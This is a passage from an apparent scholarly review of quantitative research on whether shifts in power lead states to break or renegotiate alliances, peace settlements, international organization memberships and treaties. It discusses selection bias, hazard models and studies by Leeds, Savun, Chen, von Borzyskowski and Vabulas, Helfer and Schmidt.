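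The effect on the figures can be large. Suppose 90 of every 100 alliances are reliable and 10 are not, and attackers challenge one in ten of the reliable alliances but half of the unreliable ones. Then 9 reliable alliances and 5 unreliable ones face war. The observed failure rate is 36 percent, although only 10 percent of all the alliances would have failed. Leeds's 6 and 41 percent likewise cover only states whose alliances had faced war, and both figures would probably be lower for alliances in general.

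Leeds was aware of the problem, and she included the measure of whether the ally was an original target partly to capture information that attackers had about an alliance but her model left out. The measure is crude, and it had no significant effect in Long's reanalysis. A fuller treatment would have to model the signing of the alliance, the start of a dispute, its escalation to war and the ally's final decision. Both Leeds and Long modelled only the ally's final decision.

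If attackers look for unreliable alliances and power shifts make alliances unreliable, then power shifts should attract attackers. Johnson and Joiner (2021), in *Power changes, alliance credibility, and extended deterrence*, tested this on members of defensive alliances between 1816 and 2000. States were more likely to become targets in militarized disputes, which involve the threat, display or use of force but mostly stop short of war, if their allies' power had changed significantly since the alliance began.

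This evidence is useful because it does not depend on anyone's judgement about who broke a promise, and because it extends past 1944. However, an ally that has lost power offers less protection even if it is perfectly loyal, so an attacker might be responding to its weakness rather than to doubts about its word. Allies that have gained power provide a better test. If attackers challenge their partners more often too, weakness can't be the reason, and doubt about the allies' loyalty becomes much more plausible. An average across gains and losses of power can't separate the two explanations.

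Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, assume that a state knows at least as much about its own ally as its enemies do. A target that doubts its ally therefore has good reason to make concessions when an enemy challenges it, because it may otherwise have to fight alone. They tested this on pairs of potential challengers and targets from 1816 to 2000, using shifts in the allies' military capabilities as a sign of unreliability. Disputes were more likely to begin but less likely to escalate where such shifts had occurred.

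A power shift can thus badly damage an alliance without producing a violation, because the exposed member backs down before its ally has to choose whether to honour the alliance. Leeds's data cover only wars, where nobody backed down, so they can miss weakness that appears in disputes.

This selection probably makes power shifts look less harmful in her comparison than they are, though it is hard to say exactly how it distorts the results. An attacker who sees no power shift needs some other reason to doubt the alliance, such as a report that the ally's government has lost interest. The unchanged alliances that end up at war should therefore be less reliable than unchanged alliances in general. A state whose ally's power has changed will tend to risk war only if it has some private reason to trust that ally. Both tendencies would narrow the difference in reliability between the two groups.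 This inference comes from the models, and nobody can confirm it from wars alone.

### Lower fulfilment after 1945

Leeds's data end in 1944. Later counts that include the Cold War and after have found allies considerably less reliable.

| Study | Period | What it counts | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Alliances | 74.5% |
| *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* | 1816–1944 | Decisions by individual states | 80.4% |
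| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Alliances of all types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence alliances | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence alliances | 14% |
| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | About two centuries | Alliances | About two-thirds |

Allies honoured their defence commitments much less often after 1945. FFI counts 59 tests of defence alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Combined with the percentages, those counts imply that allies honoured about 36 of the first 59 commitments (61 percent) and only 6 of the last 43.

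FFI doubts that allies became so much less faithful, mostly for good reasons. The data include only interstate wars that caused at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months, and such wars have become rarer while alliances have multiplied. War tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. Many of the most important alliances are therefore missing from the data. NATO's only formal activation of its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, does not count, because the attacker was not a state.

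Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear weapons may have kept the strongest states and their allies out of the sample. If so, Smith's selection problem is worse after 1945 than before, and the 14 percent is weak evidence of how the untested alliances would have performed.

The standard for honouring a promise is also strict. An ally counts as having joined a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Weapons, bases and naval patrols do not qualify. By this standard the United States honoured none of its alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003, which is a reason to doubt the standard.

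FFI finds five American cases behind that result. One is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by the government in Taiwan. The United States sent warships and escorted Taiwanese supply convoys but did not enter the fighting. Its treaty with Taiwan, like most of its bilateral defence treaties, required it only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". It is far from clear that the United States broke that promise by escorting convoys instead of fighting.

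Two more of the five cases come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had treaty commitments to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

The newest estimate, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, is less pessimistic, but it also shows lower reliability after 1945, especially among alliances with more than two members. They attribute the low figure for those larger alliances to a small number of closely related cases. One war can activate the promises of many members at once, and if they all stay out, that single war weighs heavily in the total.

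Even a real decline would not show whether power shifts have become better or worse at predicting violations, because these counts measure how often allies keep their promises, not which changes lead them to break those promises. The 143 decisions Leeds studied remain the main direct evidence that power shifts lead to violations in wartime. For the period since 1945, the evidence is indirect and comes from the disputes studied by Johnson and Joiner and by Johnson and Wolford.

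## How alliances end before their term

Most alliances never face a war that tests them, and many end in peacetime. Studies of how long alliances last therefore cover endings that studies of wartime decisions leave out. Their clearest result about power is that the hazard of violation is about 2.5 times as high once a member's share of world power has changed by more than 10 percent since signing. The evidence that such shifts also lead allies to renegotiate is much weaker.

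### Early studies and the five-year window

According to Miyaoka, Morrow's 1991 article on asymmetric alliances included a statistical test of 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. Morrow expected states whose power was changing to end their alliances more often, and he found evidence that they did.

According to neorealist theory, states choose their allies in response to the distribution of power, so a change of regime should make little difference. Siverson and Starr tested this on Europe between 1816 and 1965 in *Regime Change and the Restructuring of Alliances* (1994). They found that states restructured their alliances after regime changes that foreigners imposed, those that followed a revolution, and nonviolent ones during a political crisis. The effects remained when they controlled for changes in the distribution of power, so a revolution seems to affect alliances by more than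 weakening the state. This is only indirect evidence about why states leave alliances, because joining a new one also counts as restructuring.

*Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (Bennett 1997) compared four explanations of how long alliances last, using the same 207 alliances. The explanations were that allies pool their strength, that they trade security for autonomy (Morrow's idea), that domestic politics affects duration, and that alliances build institutions that hold them together. Bennett found support for parts of the security-autonomy and domestic politics explanations. The results for pooled strength were mixed, with one factor significant in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Alliances also became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions strengthen them over time.

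Morrow and Bennett each divided an alliance's life into five-year periods and asked whether a change during a period made the alliance more likely to end in that period. Leeds and Savun object that this method leaves out the conditions under which the members signed.

Suppose a state loses 30 percent of its share of world power in the first five years of an alliance and then holds steady, and its ally leaves in year eight. The analysis would count the first window against the theory because the alliance survived a large change in power, and the second because the alliance ended when power was steady. Yet the earlier loss of power may well be why the ally left.

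Slow changes are also hard to see in a five-year window. A state whose share grows by 1.5 percent a year gains less than 8 percent in that time, but after twenty years its share is about 35 percent larger than at signing. A window can even match the end of an alliance with a change that came after it, as when a state loses its ally in the first year and doubles its army in the fourth because it now has to defend itself.

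This may explain why Bennett found that older alliances were more fragile. If small changes accumulate and the windows miss them, an alliance's age will be a proxy for those changes. Leeds's wartime study is consistent with this explanation, since she found no separate effect of age once she included change since signing.

Measuring change since signing ignores when the change happened. An alliance in its thirtieth year that absorbed a power shift in its second looks the same as one in which a member has just collapsed. If allies react mostly to recent shifts, the average effect will understate the risk that an alliance ends in the first few years after a shift. Change since signing is still the better test of whether states abandon agreements that no longer fit the conditions under which they signed.

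### Several ways to end, one model

The 304 alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample lasted for very different lengths of time depending on how they ended.

| Ending | Alliances | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Violation or abrogation | 105 | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 14.3 years |
| Scheduled expiry | 47 | 7.9 years |
| Loss of independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Censored: still in force in 2001, or continued by a successor treaty | 44 | Not calculated |

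The alliances that ran to their scheduled end were the shortest-lived, because many treaties have short terms. Two states that keep a five-year pact for all five years have been fully reliable. Researchers who treat a long life as a sign of reliability will therefore mistake some reliable alliances for unreliable ones.

Leeds and Savun circulated their study in 2006 and published it in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*. A table from the published article, reprinted in Chen's *Holding Hands While Parting Ways* (2016), confirms that the counts and average lengths are the same in both versions. The hazard estimates given here come from the 2006 version.

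The sample leaves out alliances with more than two members, so the results don't cover NATO or the Warsaw Pact. It also leaves out treaties that contain only a promise not to attack. Leeds and Savun had a good reason to exclude these pacts, which require no active cooperation and probably end for different reasons than other alliances do. However, states often sign non-aggression pacts with potential enemies, and bargaining theory applies most directly to such agreements.

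Competing-risks analysis calculates a separate rate for each way an alliance can end. Suppose 100 alliances are in force at the start of a year. During the year, three end in violation, two end in renegotiation, one expires on schedule, and one ends because an outsider conquers a member. That year's violation rate is 3 in 100, and its renegotiation rate is 2 in 100. The next year begins with the 93 alliances that remain. An alliance that expires after five years therefore contributes five years without a violation and then leaves the calculation. The model estimates how much each factor, such as a power shift, raises or lowers each rate.

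Assuming these risks are independent could bias the results. If governments about to walk out often get new terms instead, renegotiation removes the alliances closest to violation, and the model may understate how often a power shift brings an alliance close to breaking.

### Power shifts and violation

Leeds and Savun estimated the effect of four changes on the hazard of premature termination, and then on violation and renegotiation separately.

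| Change | Premature termination | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has moved by more than 10% since signing | +88% | +154% | +30% (not significant) |
| A member's domestic institutions have changed since signing | +53% | +76% | +15% (not significant) |
| The external threat to a member has fallen by more than 30% since signing | +62% | +37% (not significant) | +67% (weak evidence) |
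| A member forms a new outside alliance that year | +226% | +119% | +520% |

The first column gives the published percentages, and the others are calculated from the published coefficients. A coefficient in a Cox model is the natural logarithm of a hazard ratio. The coefficient for power shifts and violation is 0.934, so the hazard of violation is e^0.934, or about 2.5, times as high with a shift as without one.

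Violation is still uncommon in any one year. The 105 violations occurred over roughly 4,000 combined alliance years, which is fewer than 3 per 100 alliances a year. If the rate were 1.5 percent a year without a power shift and 3.8 percent with one, and nothing else ended the alliance first, the chance of a violation over ten years would rise from about 14 percent to about 32 percent. On these assumptions, most alliances would get through the decade after a power shift without a violation.

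The estimates are too imprecise to show that power shifts break alliances but do not cause renegotiation. Their standard errors imply a 95 percent range for the hazard ratio of about 1.4 to 4.6 for violation and about 0.6 to 2.7 for renegotiation. The range for renegotiation includes both no effect and an effect as large as the central estimate for violation.

Renegotiation also covers opposite kinds of change. East Germany and Czechoslovakia drew closer when they expanded their 1967 defence treaty in 1977, while allies who replace a promise to defend each other with a promise to consult are moving apart. A power shift could plausibly lead to either. When Leeds and Savun separately examined the 39 renegotiations that weakened the members' obligations, they found a pattern more like the one for violation. They were wary of drawing conclusions from so few cases, but the pattern suggests that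 the overall result for renegotiation is weak partly because it combines these opposite changes.

If many states whose power has changed wait for their treaties to expire, power shifts should also predict scheduled expiry. Leeds and Savun tested this and found no significant effect, but with only 47 expiries the test had little chance of detecting one.

Their results cannot show which member left. They analysed each alliance as a whole, because each government usually blames the other when an alliance fails. They also counted gains and losses of power together, so the results cannot separate the alliance-value argument from bargaining theory.

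Something other than power may explain part of the association. Major wars redistribute world power and also realign states, and the main model does not control for them separately. A government that plans to leave an alliance may also build up its forces first, which would raise its CINC score before the exit. Neither seems likely to explain a ratio of 2.5 on its own, but both would make the ratio larger than the true effect.

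### Weaker threats and new partners

The evidence that alliances end because of power shifts is stronger than the evidence that they end because a threat has receded. The threat explanation is probably the most intuitive one, since if states form alliances because they feel threatened, they should lose interest when the threat recedes.

Past disputes are a poor measure of the threat to an alliance member, because a successful alliance prevents disputes. Leeds and Savun instead added up the CINC scores of each member's neighbours and the world's major powers, excluding the member's allies and states with similar foreign policies. By this measure, a threat could shrink because a hostile state grew weaker or changed its policies.

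Leeds and Savun found that reduced threat raised the hazard of premature termination by 62 percent when they counted only falls of more than 30 percent. They tried cut-offs from 10 to 50 percent, but the effect was statistically significant only at 30 percent, though it had the same sign at the others. They report that the standard errors were smallest at 30 percent. Choosing a cut-off partly because it gives the most precise estimate makes a chance result more likely, so the 62 percent estimate deserves less confidence than the 88 percent estimate for power. The published article's abstract lists changes in power, institutions and outside alliances as examples of what makes abrogation more likely, but does not mention threat. Leeds and Savun note that Bennett also tested changes in the power of allies relative to their enemies and found no support for an effect.

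Threats may still matter, since Leeds and Savun describe their measure of threat as approximate and probably very noisy. It also overlaps with the measure of power. When a hostile great power collapses, the threat to its neighbours falls and their CINC scores rise, so some of the power shifts in the data may reflect the collapse of a common enemy.

The largest number in the table, the 226 percent increase when a member forms a new outside alliance, is the hardest to interpret. A new partner can make an old one unnecessary, or make it impossible to coordinate policy with both. But a government that has already decided to leave may look for a replacement first. Leeds and Savun think the estimate probably reflects both effects and call its size misleading. Either way, a new alliance may still be a useful warning sign of abrogation.

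When an ally gains a new partner, the result can be a renegotiated treaty rather than a broken one. In Leeds and Savun's model, a new outside alliance raised the hazard of renegotiation to about six times its usual level, far more than it raised the hazard of violation. Chen also found that outside alliances made members of bilateral alliances more likely to revise their treaty, using data from 1945 to 2001. One possible reason is that an ally with an alternative can make a more believable threat to leave, which gives its partner a reason to offer better terms.

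### New leaders with different supporters

A state can change what it wants from an alliance without a change in its power or constitution. The Polity scores that Leeds and Savun used would normally stay the same after an election that replaces a party backed by business owners with one backed by trade unions, or after a palace coup that shifts influence from landowners to the army.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, collected data on bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 and on leadership changes in which the new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the previous one. Such changes made an alliance more likely to end before its scheduled date in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

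Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that although democracies replace their leaders more often, the way they choose leaders and make policy gives a new leader less reason, and less opportunity, to change course. They found the same pattern in votes at the United Nations General Assembly and in economic sanctions. Trade was the exception, since trade policy was more likely to change under a leader with new supporters in democracies too.

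Leeds and Savun also found that each democratic member lowered the hazard of violation by 55 percent, which would imply a reduction of about 80 percent for an alliance between two democracies. Only 7 percent of the alliances in the sample had two democratic members, though, so the 80 percent figure depends on few cases.

These findings limit how well a power shift alone predicts abrogation. Two states whose capabilities have changed equally may treat their allies quite differently if one has kept the same ruling coalition and the other has just changed regimes. Power and domestic politics can also change together, as they did in Russia in 1917. Leeds and Savun's model estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant, but it is hard to say what that would mean for a revolution in the middle of a world war.

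### What treaty terms seem to change

Negotiators can do little about future power shifts, but they do control the text. Leeds and Savun examined four features of treaty design.

About 47 percent of the alliances also included promises on other subjects, such as trade, borders or minority rights. These alliances had a 62 percent lower hazard of violation. This fits the argument that a government that breaks the military part of such an agreement may lose the rest too.

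About 70 percent of the treaties set a duration or gave conditions for ending the alliance. Their hazard of renegotiation was 168 percent higher than that of the other treaties. Leeds and Savun suggest that such clauses may lead allies to renegotiate instead of breaking the treaty. Their estimates only partly support this, because the hazard of violation was almost the same with or without these clauses.

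Formal treaties that needed domestic approval were no less likely to end in violation than exchanges of notes or executive agreements. They may be harder to renegotiate, since their estimated hazard of renegotiation was 60 percent lower, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

A third of the alliances Leeds and Savun studied required some peacetime military coordination, such as joint planning. Each step up their three-level scale of coordination roughly doubled the hazard of violation. They had expected coordination to make allies more faithful, because the members had invested in something useful. Leeds and Sezi Anac found a similar pattern in a separate study of alliances activated by war.

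Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation for the last result, but suggest that demanding treaties may fail before the members have carried them out. In 1980 Syria and Libya agreed to integrate their armed forces completely. According to Chen, the agreement collapsed after three months because the two countries disagreed about the form of their planned single state. A few such failures could make close coordination appear to raise the risk of early termination, even if it strengthens the alliances that survive the first year. Excluding multilateral alliances also affects the result, because it removes NATO, the best-known example of a long-lived alliance with close peacetime coordination.

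A more basic problem with all four results is that governments choose the terms of their treaties. Friendly states may find it easier to add a trade agreement to an alliance, and states that fear betrayal by their partners may insist on joint commands.

An invented example shows how far this could mislead. Suppose that 20 percent of alliances between friendly states and 50 percent of alliances between wary ones end in violation, whether or not they include a trade clause. Suppose also that 80 of 100 friendly pairs include a clause, but only 20 of 100 wary pairs do. Among the 100 alliances with a clause, 26 will end in violation (16 friendly and 10 wary), compared with 44 of the 100 without one (4 friendly and 40 wary). The clauses will appear to cut violations by about two-fifths even though they have no effect.

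Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a clause from the effect of the circumstances that led governments to choose it. They argue that negotiators would be unlikely to bother with design features that made no difference. This is reasonable, but negotiators can be wrong about what works, and a clause can serve another purpose, such as winning votes at home. The result on democracy has the same problem, because Chiba and colleagues find evidence that democracies choose more limited promises. A government that wants a durable alliance can take the 62 percent figure as a reason to link the alliance to trade, but it should not expect that much benefit from adding the clause.

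### Alliances between major and minor powers

Nearly half of the alliances in the sample joined one major power to one minor power. These alliances had a 59 percent lower hazard of violation, and about a 46 percent lower hazard of renegotiation, than alliances between states of the same rank. A large difference in power evidently does not threaten an alliance in itself, but a change in power after signing predicts violation.

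The result supports Morrow's view that a major power and a minor power in an alliance each supply something the other lacks. But Leeds and Savun note that Bennett's earlier analysis did not support Morrow's finding that such alliances last longer.

It also seems to conflict with Leeds's wartime study, in which major powers were more likely than others to break their promises. But the wartime study followed individual states' decisions in wars before 1945, while Leeds and Savun followed whole alliances, mostly in peacetime, through to 2001. An alliance between a superpower and a small neighbour may last for decades because nobody asks the superpower to fight for its neighbour.

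Morrow predicts more specifically that a change in the minor power's strength should rarely end an asymmetric alliance. Leeds and Savun's reported model does not test this, because it estimates one average effect of power shifts for all alliances. A test would have to estimate the effect separately for asymmetric and symmetric alliances, and distinguish the minor power's shifts from the major power's. The 2.5 figure may therefore not fit a particular case, since the true ratio could be much lower when the minor power's strength is what changed.

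### Bargaining, delay and empty alliances

Chen's study examines what allies do after they become dissatisfied but before they leave. Usually one ally asks for a change, and the other can negotiate, end the alliance or avoid the question. Negotiation is difficult because each side has an incentive to exaggerate its grievances and hide what it would accept. Each also wants to know whether the other will stay committed after they agree on new terms.

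In the bilateral alliances Chen studied, treaty revision was more likely when a member publicly requested renegotiation and when there were fixed assets connected with the alliance. Such assets presumably matter because they are costly to abandon and so signal that a partner intends to stay. More developed alliance institutions did not help members resolve their differences.

Britain and Japan revised their 1902 alliance in 1905 and 1911. By 1905 Japan was close to defeating Russia, which ended Britain's worry about a Russian advance in Manchuria but created a new one about Japan's intentions in China. The alliance survived this shift in power because the two governments changed its terms. Half a century later, China and the Soviet Union failed to adjust the terms of their alliance. China wanted missiles and nuclear arms, while the Soviet Union tried to restrain China's policy towards Taiwan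 by limiting its access to advanced weapons. In Chen's account, these efforts increased the distrust between them.

Allies can also postpone the problem. During the 1970s the United States improved relations with the government in Beijing while keeping its defence treaty with Taiwan in force. Chen describes this as a successful strategy of delay, which preserved the alliance without resolving the disagreement. In a dataset of alliance endings, each of those years counts as one the alliance survived.

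A treaty can therefore lose much of its value long before it ends. *How a US Suez Moment Could Hollow the US Alliance System* (2025) considers what might happen if a sudden setback exposed a decline in American military capability, as the Suez crisis of 1956 did for Britain. In one scenario, NATO and the American alliances in the Indo-Pacific become "nominal shells". In the other, the allies adapt and the United States becomes first among equals. Both scenarios are hypothetical, so they cannot show how often alliances decay in this way. Neither requires anyone to renounce a treaty, so researchers who counted only terminations would record the same result for both.

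## Peace settlements, international organizations and other treaties

Power shifts also matter for agreements other than alliances, but not always in the same way. After a war, fighting is more likely to resume if the balance of power between the former enemies has changed. International organizations tend to lose members whose power is declining, while rising members have reason to stay. Researchers have good counts of how often states leave treaties in general, but the counts don't record whether those states' power had changed.

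### When the balance shifts after a war

Peace settlements fit the bargaining model better than alliances do, because former enemies have divided something both wanted. Both sides have also learned from the war roughly what they could win by force.

Suzanne Werner's *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) examines why wars resume. Peace might fail because the war left the underlying issues unresolved, because nothing enforced the settlement, or because one side came to want different terms. Werner found that war was more likely to resume when the former enemies' relative capabilities had changed, which supports the last explanation.

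Werner measures the two parties' power relative to each other. Leeds found that shifts in relative power had no such effect among allies, so Werner's finding is the closest statistical support for the claim that a state may overturn an agreement once it has grown stronger relative to the other party.

However, it concerns the return of war, which differs from violating a treaty. A loser that stops paying reparations has broken the settlement even if the winner tolerates it, and two governments that peacefully redraw a border have replaced the settlement without breaking it. Neither case would count as a failure of peace. As with alliances, a government may have built up its forces because it had already decided to act. A change in the balance also does not show whether the rising or the declining side attacked.

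### Good terms or strong enforcement

If peace fails because the terms no longer fit, stronger enforcement may not save it. Werner and Yuen (2005) argue in *Making and Keeping Peace* that getting the terms right, and keeping them right, may matter more than any rewards or penalties written into the agreement. They found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars with consistent battle results, presumably because both sides could then predict how another war would go.

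The bargaining model helps explain the result on outside pressure. In the earlier example, one side would win with probability 0.7, fighting costs each side 0.1, and the acceptable shares run from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose a great power then threatens both sides with sanctions, which raises each side's cost of fighting to 0.3 and widens the acceptable range to between 0.4 and 1. The two sides settle on an even split. When the great power loses interest, the range shrinks back to 0.6 to 0.8. Neither side's capabilities have changed, but the settlement fails because the stronger side can now do better by fighting than by keeping its half.

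Some researchers give more weight to the agreement's terms. Fortna (2003) argues in *Scraps of Paper?* that former enemies can make peace last by changing each other's incentives, reducing uncertainty about intentions and preventing accidents from escalating. The measures she studied include demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions to settle disputes. She found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, even after accounting for other conditions that affect its chances.

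Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover the peace after every ceasefire in an interstate war between 1914 and 2001. They found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. The longer period may partly explain the difference from Fortna's results, since it includes decades before United Nations peacekeeping existed. Still, the disagreement makes it hard to promise negotiators that better clauses will offset a later shift in power.

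The strongest result in the study by Lo and colleagues was that peace lasted longer when the war ended with one state imposing a new government on another. The effect faded with time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. This fits the logic of commitment problems. A victor that doubts its enemy will keep a promise after recovering its strength can take the extreme step of replacing the government that would have to keep it, rather than rely on the text of a settlement.

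### Why declining members leave organizations

Most international organizations rest on a treaty, and most allow members to leave after giving notice. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) summarizes the pair's 2025 book on such exits. They included only formal organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They found 488 exits from 534 such organizations since 1914, about a fifth of which were forced suspensions. The 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 average three or four a year, and the rate has not risen recently.

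They interpret withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. A member that dislikes an organization's policies, leaders or budget usually first tries to change them through its vote, money and diplomats. If that fails, it may threaten to leave, and then leave in the hope that the other members will offer reforms to get it back.

If this account is right, members with declining power should leave more often, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that they do. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it has reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can expect better terms if it waits. The declining state's reasoning resembles that behind preventive war, though withdrawal does the state far less harm than fighting would.

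Another possible explanation is that a declining state simply no longer finds membership worthwhile. Canada left three organizations after passing an austerity budget in the early 2010s, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute those exits to saving money. But the bargaining account better explains two other patterns. By some calculations, states never carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw, and about half of the states that leave an organization later return to it. States that had stopped valuing their membership would have little reason to make so many threats or return so often.

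The unfulfilled threats also complicate the finding about decline. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It won lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Counts of withdrawals omit successful threats like this one. If rising states threaten to leave as often as declining states but get their way more often, they will withdraw less and appear more loyal. A proper test would have to include threats as well as withdrawals.

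The finding is also less settled than the summary suggests. A 2019 analysis by the same two researchers covered 493 organizations since 1945, with about 200 withdrawals. It included changes in members' CINC scores, but power was not among the main factors it identified. Those were diverging preferences and contagion, followed by how democratic the country and the organization were. The later work has more cases and a longer period, which may explain the difference, but the evidence for diverging preferences has been more consistent than the evidence for power shifts.

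A member's preferences diverge when it starts to want policies that most other members oppose. Such a member is more likely to be dissatisfied and less likely to win a vote, so it has more reason to leave whether its power is rising, falling or steady. Nationalism was a poor predictor of withdrawal in both studies, partly because many nationalist governments never leave an organization.

### Does one exit lead to another?

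The two accounts by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also seem inconsistent about contagion. In their 2019 analysis, they named it as a main factor in withdrawals, but in the 2026 brief they describe most exits as one-offs and say contagion is not the norm.

Contagion can be a strong influence on exits in a statistical model even if most exits are not followed by another within a year. Suppose each of an organization's 50 remaining members normally has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving in a given year, and one exit triples this to 3 in 1,000. The chance that at least one more member leaves in the following year rises from about 5 percent to about 14 percent, so about six exits out of seven would have no follower within the year.

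The brief allows an exception for powerful states. After Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight other countries followed within five years. But the first exit may not have caused the others, because members may have had the same complaint. Several whaling states, for example, left the International Whaling Commission in response to its quotas and its 1982 moratorium.

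Many exits from international organizations also cluster in periods of upheaval. One peak came in 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization (ILO). Another came in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies. Power and preferences were both changing quickly in those years, so the clusters are poor evidence that either one alone explains the exits.

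Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals in general do not end an international organization, although the exit of founding members can make it end sooner. The departure of an economically powerful member seemed to make survival more likely, often because the organization reformed or the member returned.

### The United States' list of 66

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the United Nations system. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call a list of that length unprecedented, but they point out that few of the bodies are formal organizations. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organizations, and only a handful of them are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies outside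 the United Nations are forums, funds, coalitions or programmes. At least two of the United Nations bodies, including the United Nations University, have no member states, so no state can withdraw from them.

Diverging preferences are a much better explanation for the list of US withdrawals than declining power. A government seeking leverage would threaten the organizations that depend on it most, but the United States is staying in the United Nations, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. It is leaving smaller bodies, many of them concerned with development, the environment or gender, whose aims the Trump administration does not share.

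Some of the departures may also hurt the United States. The Nation (2026) notes that the lead and zinc group mainly supplies market data that producers use, and that an agreement on piracy in Asia, also on the list, reduces the burden on the American military.

Counting each withdrawal on the list separately could also mislead. A dataset with 66 withdrawals for 2026 would suggest a collapse of international cooperation, although all 66 came from one decision by one government. Some may never take effect, because most organizations have a waiting period of six months to a year, during which a government can change its mind. The United States has already left and rejoined UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and cultural agency, twice. Its third withdrawal, announced in 2025, takes effect on 31 December 2026.

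### How often states leave treaties

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first broad count of exits from multilateral treaties, including those that create no organization. Between 1945 and 2004, states filed 1,547 notices of denunciation or withdrawal, which are the same legal act. They ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or roughly 21 ratifications for every exit. As a share of the ratifications accumulated since 1945, exits stayed level or fell slightly.

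The exits were concentrated in a few agreements. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member this way. Older treaties were more likely to have lost one. Among those from the first five years after the war, the share was 14 percent. Helfer suggests that states may be abandoning outdated agreements. Older treaties have also had more time to lose a member, so the pattern would appear even if the yearly risk never changed.

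Later researchers have reached different totals, largely because they count different things.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found 1,430 withdrawals from 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. Only 572 of these were unilateral, meaning one state left while the others remained bound. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identified more than 4,800 withdrawals from publicly registered treaties over a century.

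| Source | Period | What it counts | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022 | Voluntary exits from formal international organizations | 387 |
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | Exits from multilateral treaties with an exit clause | 1,547 |
| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | Exits from multilateral treaties in the United Nations registry | 1,430 |
| Bang-Jensen | 1919–2019 | Exits from publicly registered treaties | More than 4,800 |

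These totals all include exits that broke no promise. In some cases, a foreign ministry withdraws from treaties that no longer have any practical effect. In others, ratifying a revised convention automatically ends a state's membership of the old one. Helfer's sources rarely recorded why a state left.

Researchers who have studied why states leave treaties have often found that power has little to do with it. Bang-Jensen found that the states most prone to leaving, even after accounting for how many treaties they belong to, include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are among the most committed to international cooperation. Early ILO conventions restricted the work women could do, supposedly for their protection, and states with strong women's and workers' rights were more likely to leave them. Those governments had changed their minds about what was right, so their exits would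 be hard to predict from a CINC score.

Treaty withdrawals peaked during global transitions such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. States left economic, labour and environmental treaties more often than security agreements, so most of the evidence on treaties in general comes from areas where shifts in military power matter least.

### What leaving costs

If states could withdraw without consequences, an exit clause would offer little protection against a state whose power had changed. Schmidt estimated one possible consequence by asking whether other states become less willing to enter treaties with a state that has left one.

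Exits can prompt further exits, so Schmidt studied only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty unilaterally. For each case, he used a difference-in-differences design to compare the treaty's remaining members with similar states that had never joined it. He counted how many of the leaver's existing treaties each state ratified per year, before and after the exit. If members cut back and similar non-members do not, the exit is a likely cause.

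Members ratified 7.9 percent fewer such treaties over the seven years after the exit. This figure is the same in the working version and Schmidt's published article. An average treaty had about 25 members, each of which would have ratified about 2.1 treaties a year alongside the leaver. That is 368 ratifications over seven years, of which the exit removed about 29. Non-members showed no significant reaction.

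This harm is real but fairly small. Where it falls also fits poorly with theories of reputation, which predict that every state will learn from a public withdrawal. Schmidt argues that direct experience matters more. The United States followed the exit rules when it left the Paris climate agreement, yet the chair of a group of the least developed countries called the withdrawal a "betrayal".

Schmidt also considered whether a change in power or interests might both cause a state to leave a treaty and make others less willing to cooperate with it, even without the exit. Cooperation should then begin to fall before the exit is announced, but he found no sign of this. The test does not rule out a change at the same time as the exit, such as a new government. States that left a treaty also joined fewer treaties afterwards, so something about them had probably changed.

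The 7.9 percent estimate applies to lawful exits. The timing of all but two of the 222 withdrawals complied with the treaty's exit clause, and the registry does not record states that stop complying without formally withdrawing. Only nine of the exits were from security treaties. The estimate therefore does not measure the penalty for breaking an alliance or a peace settlement, which is probably higher.

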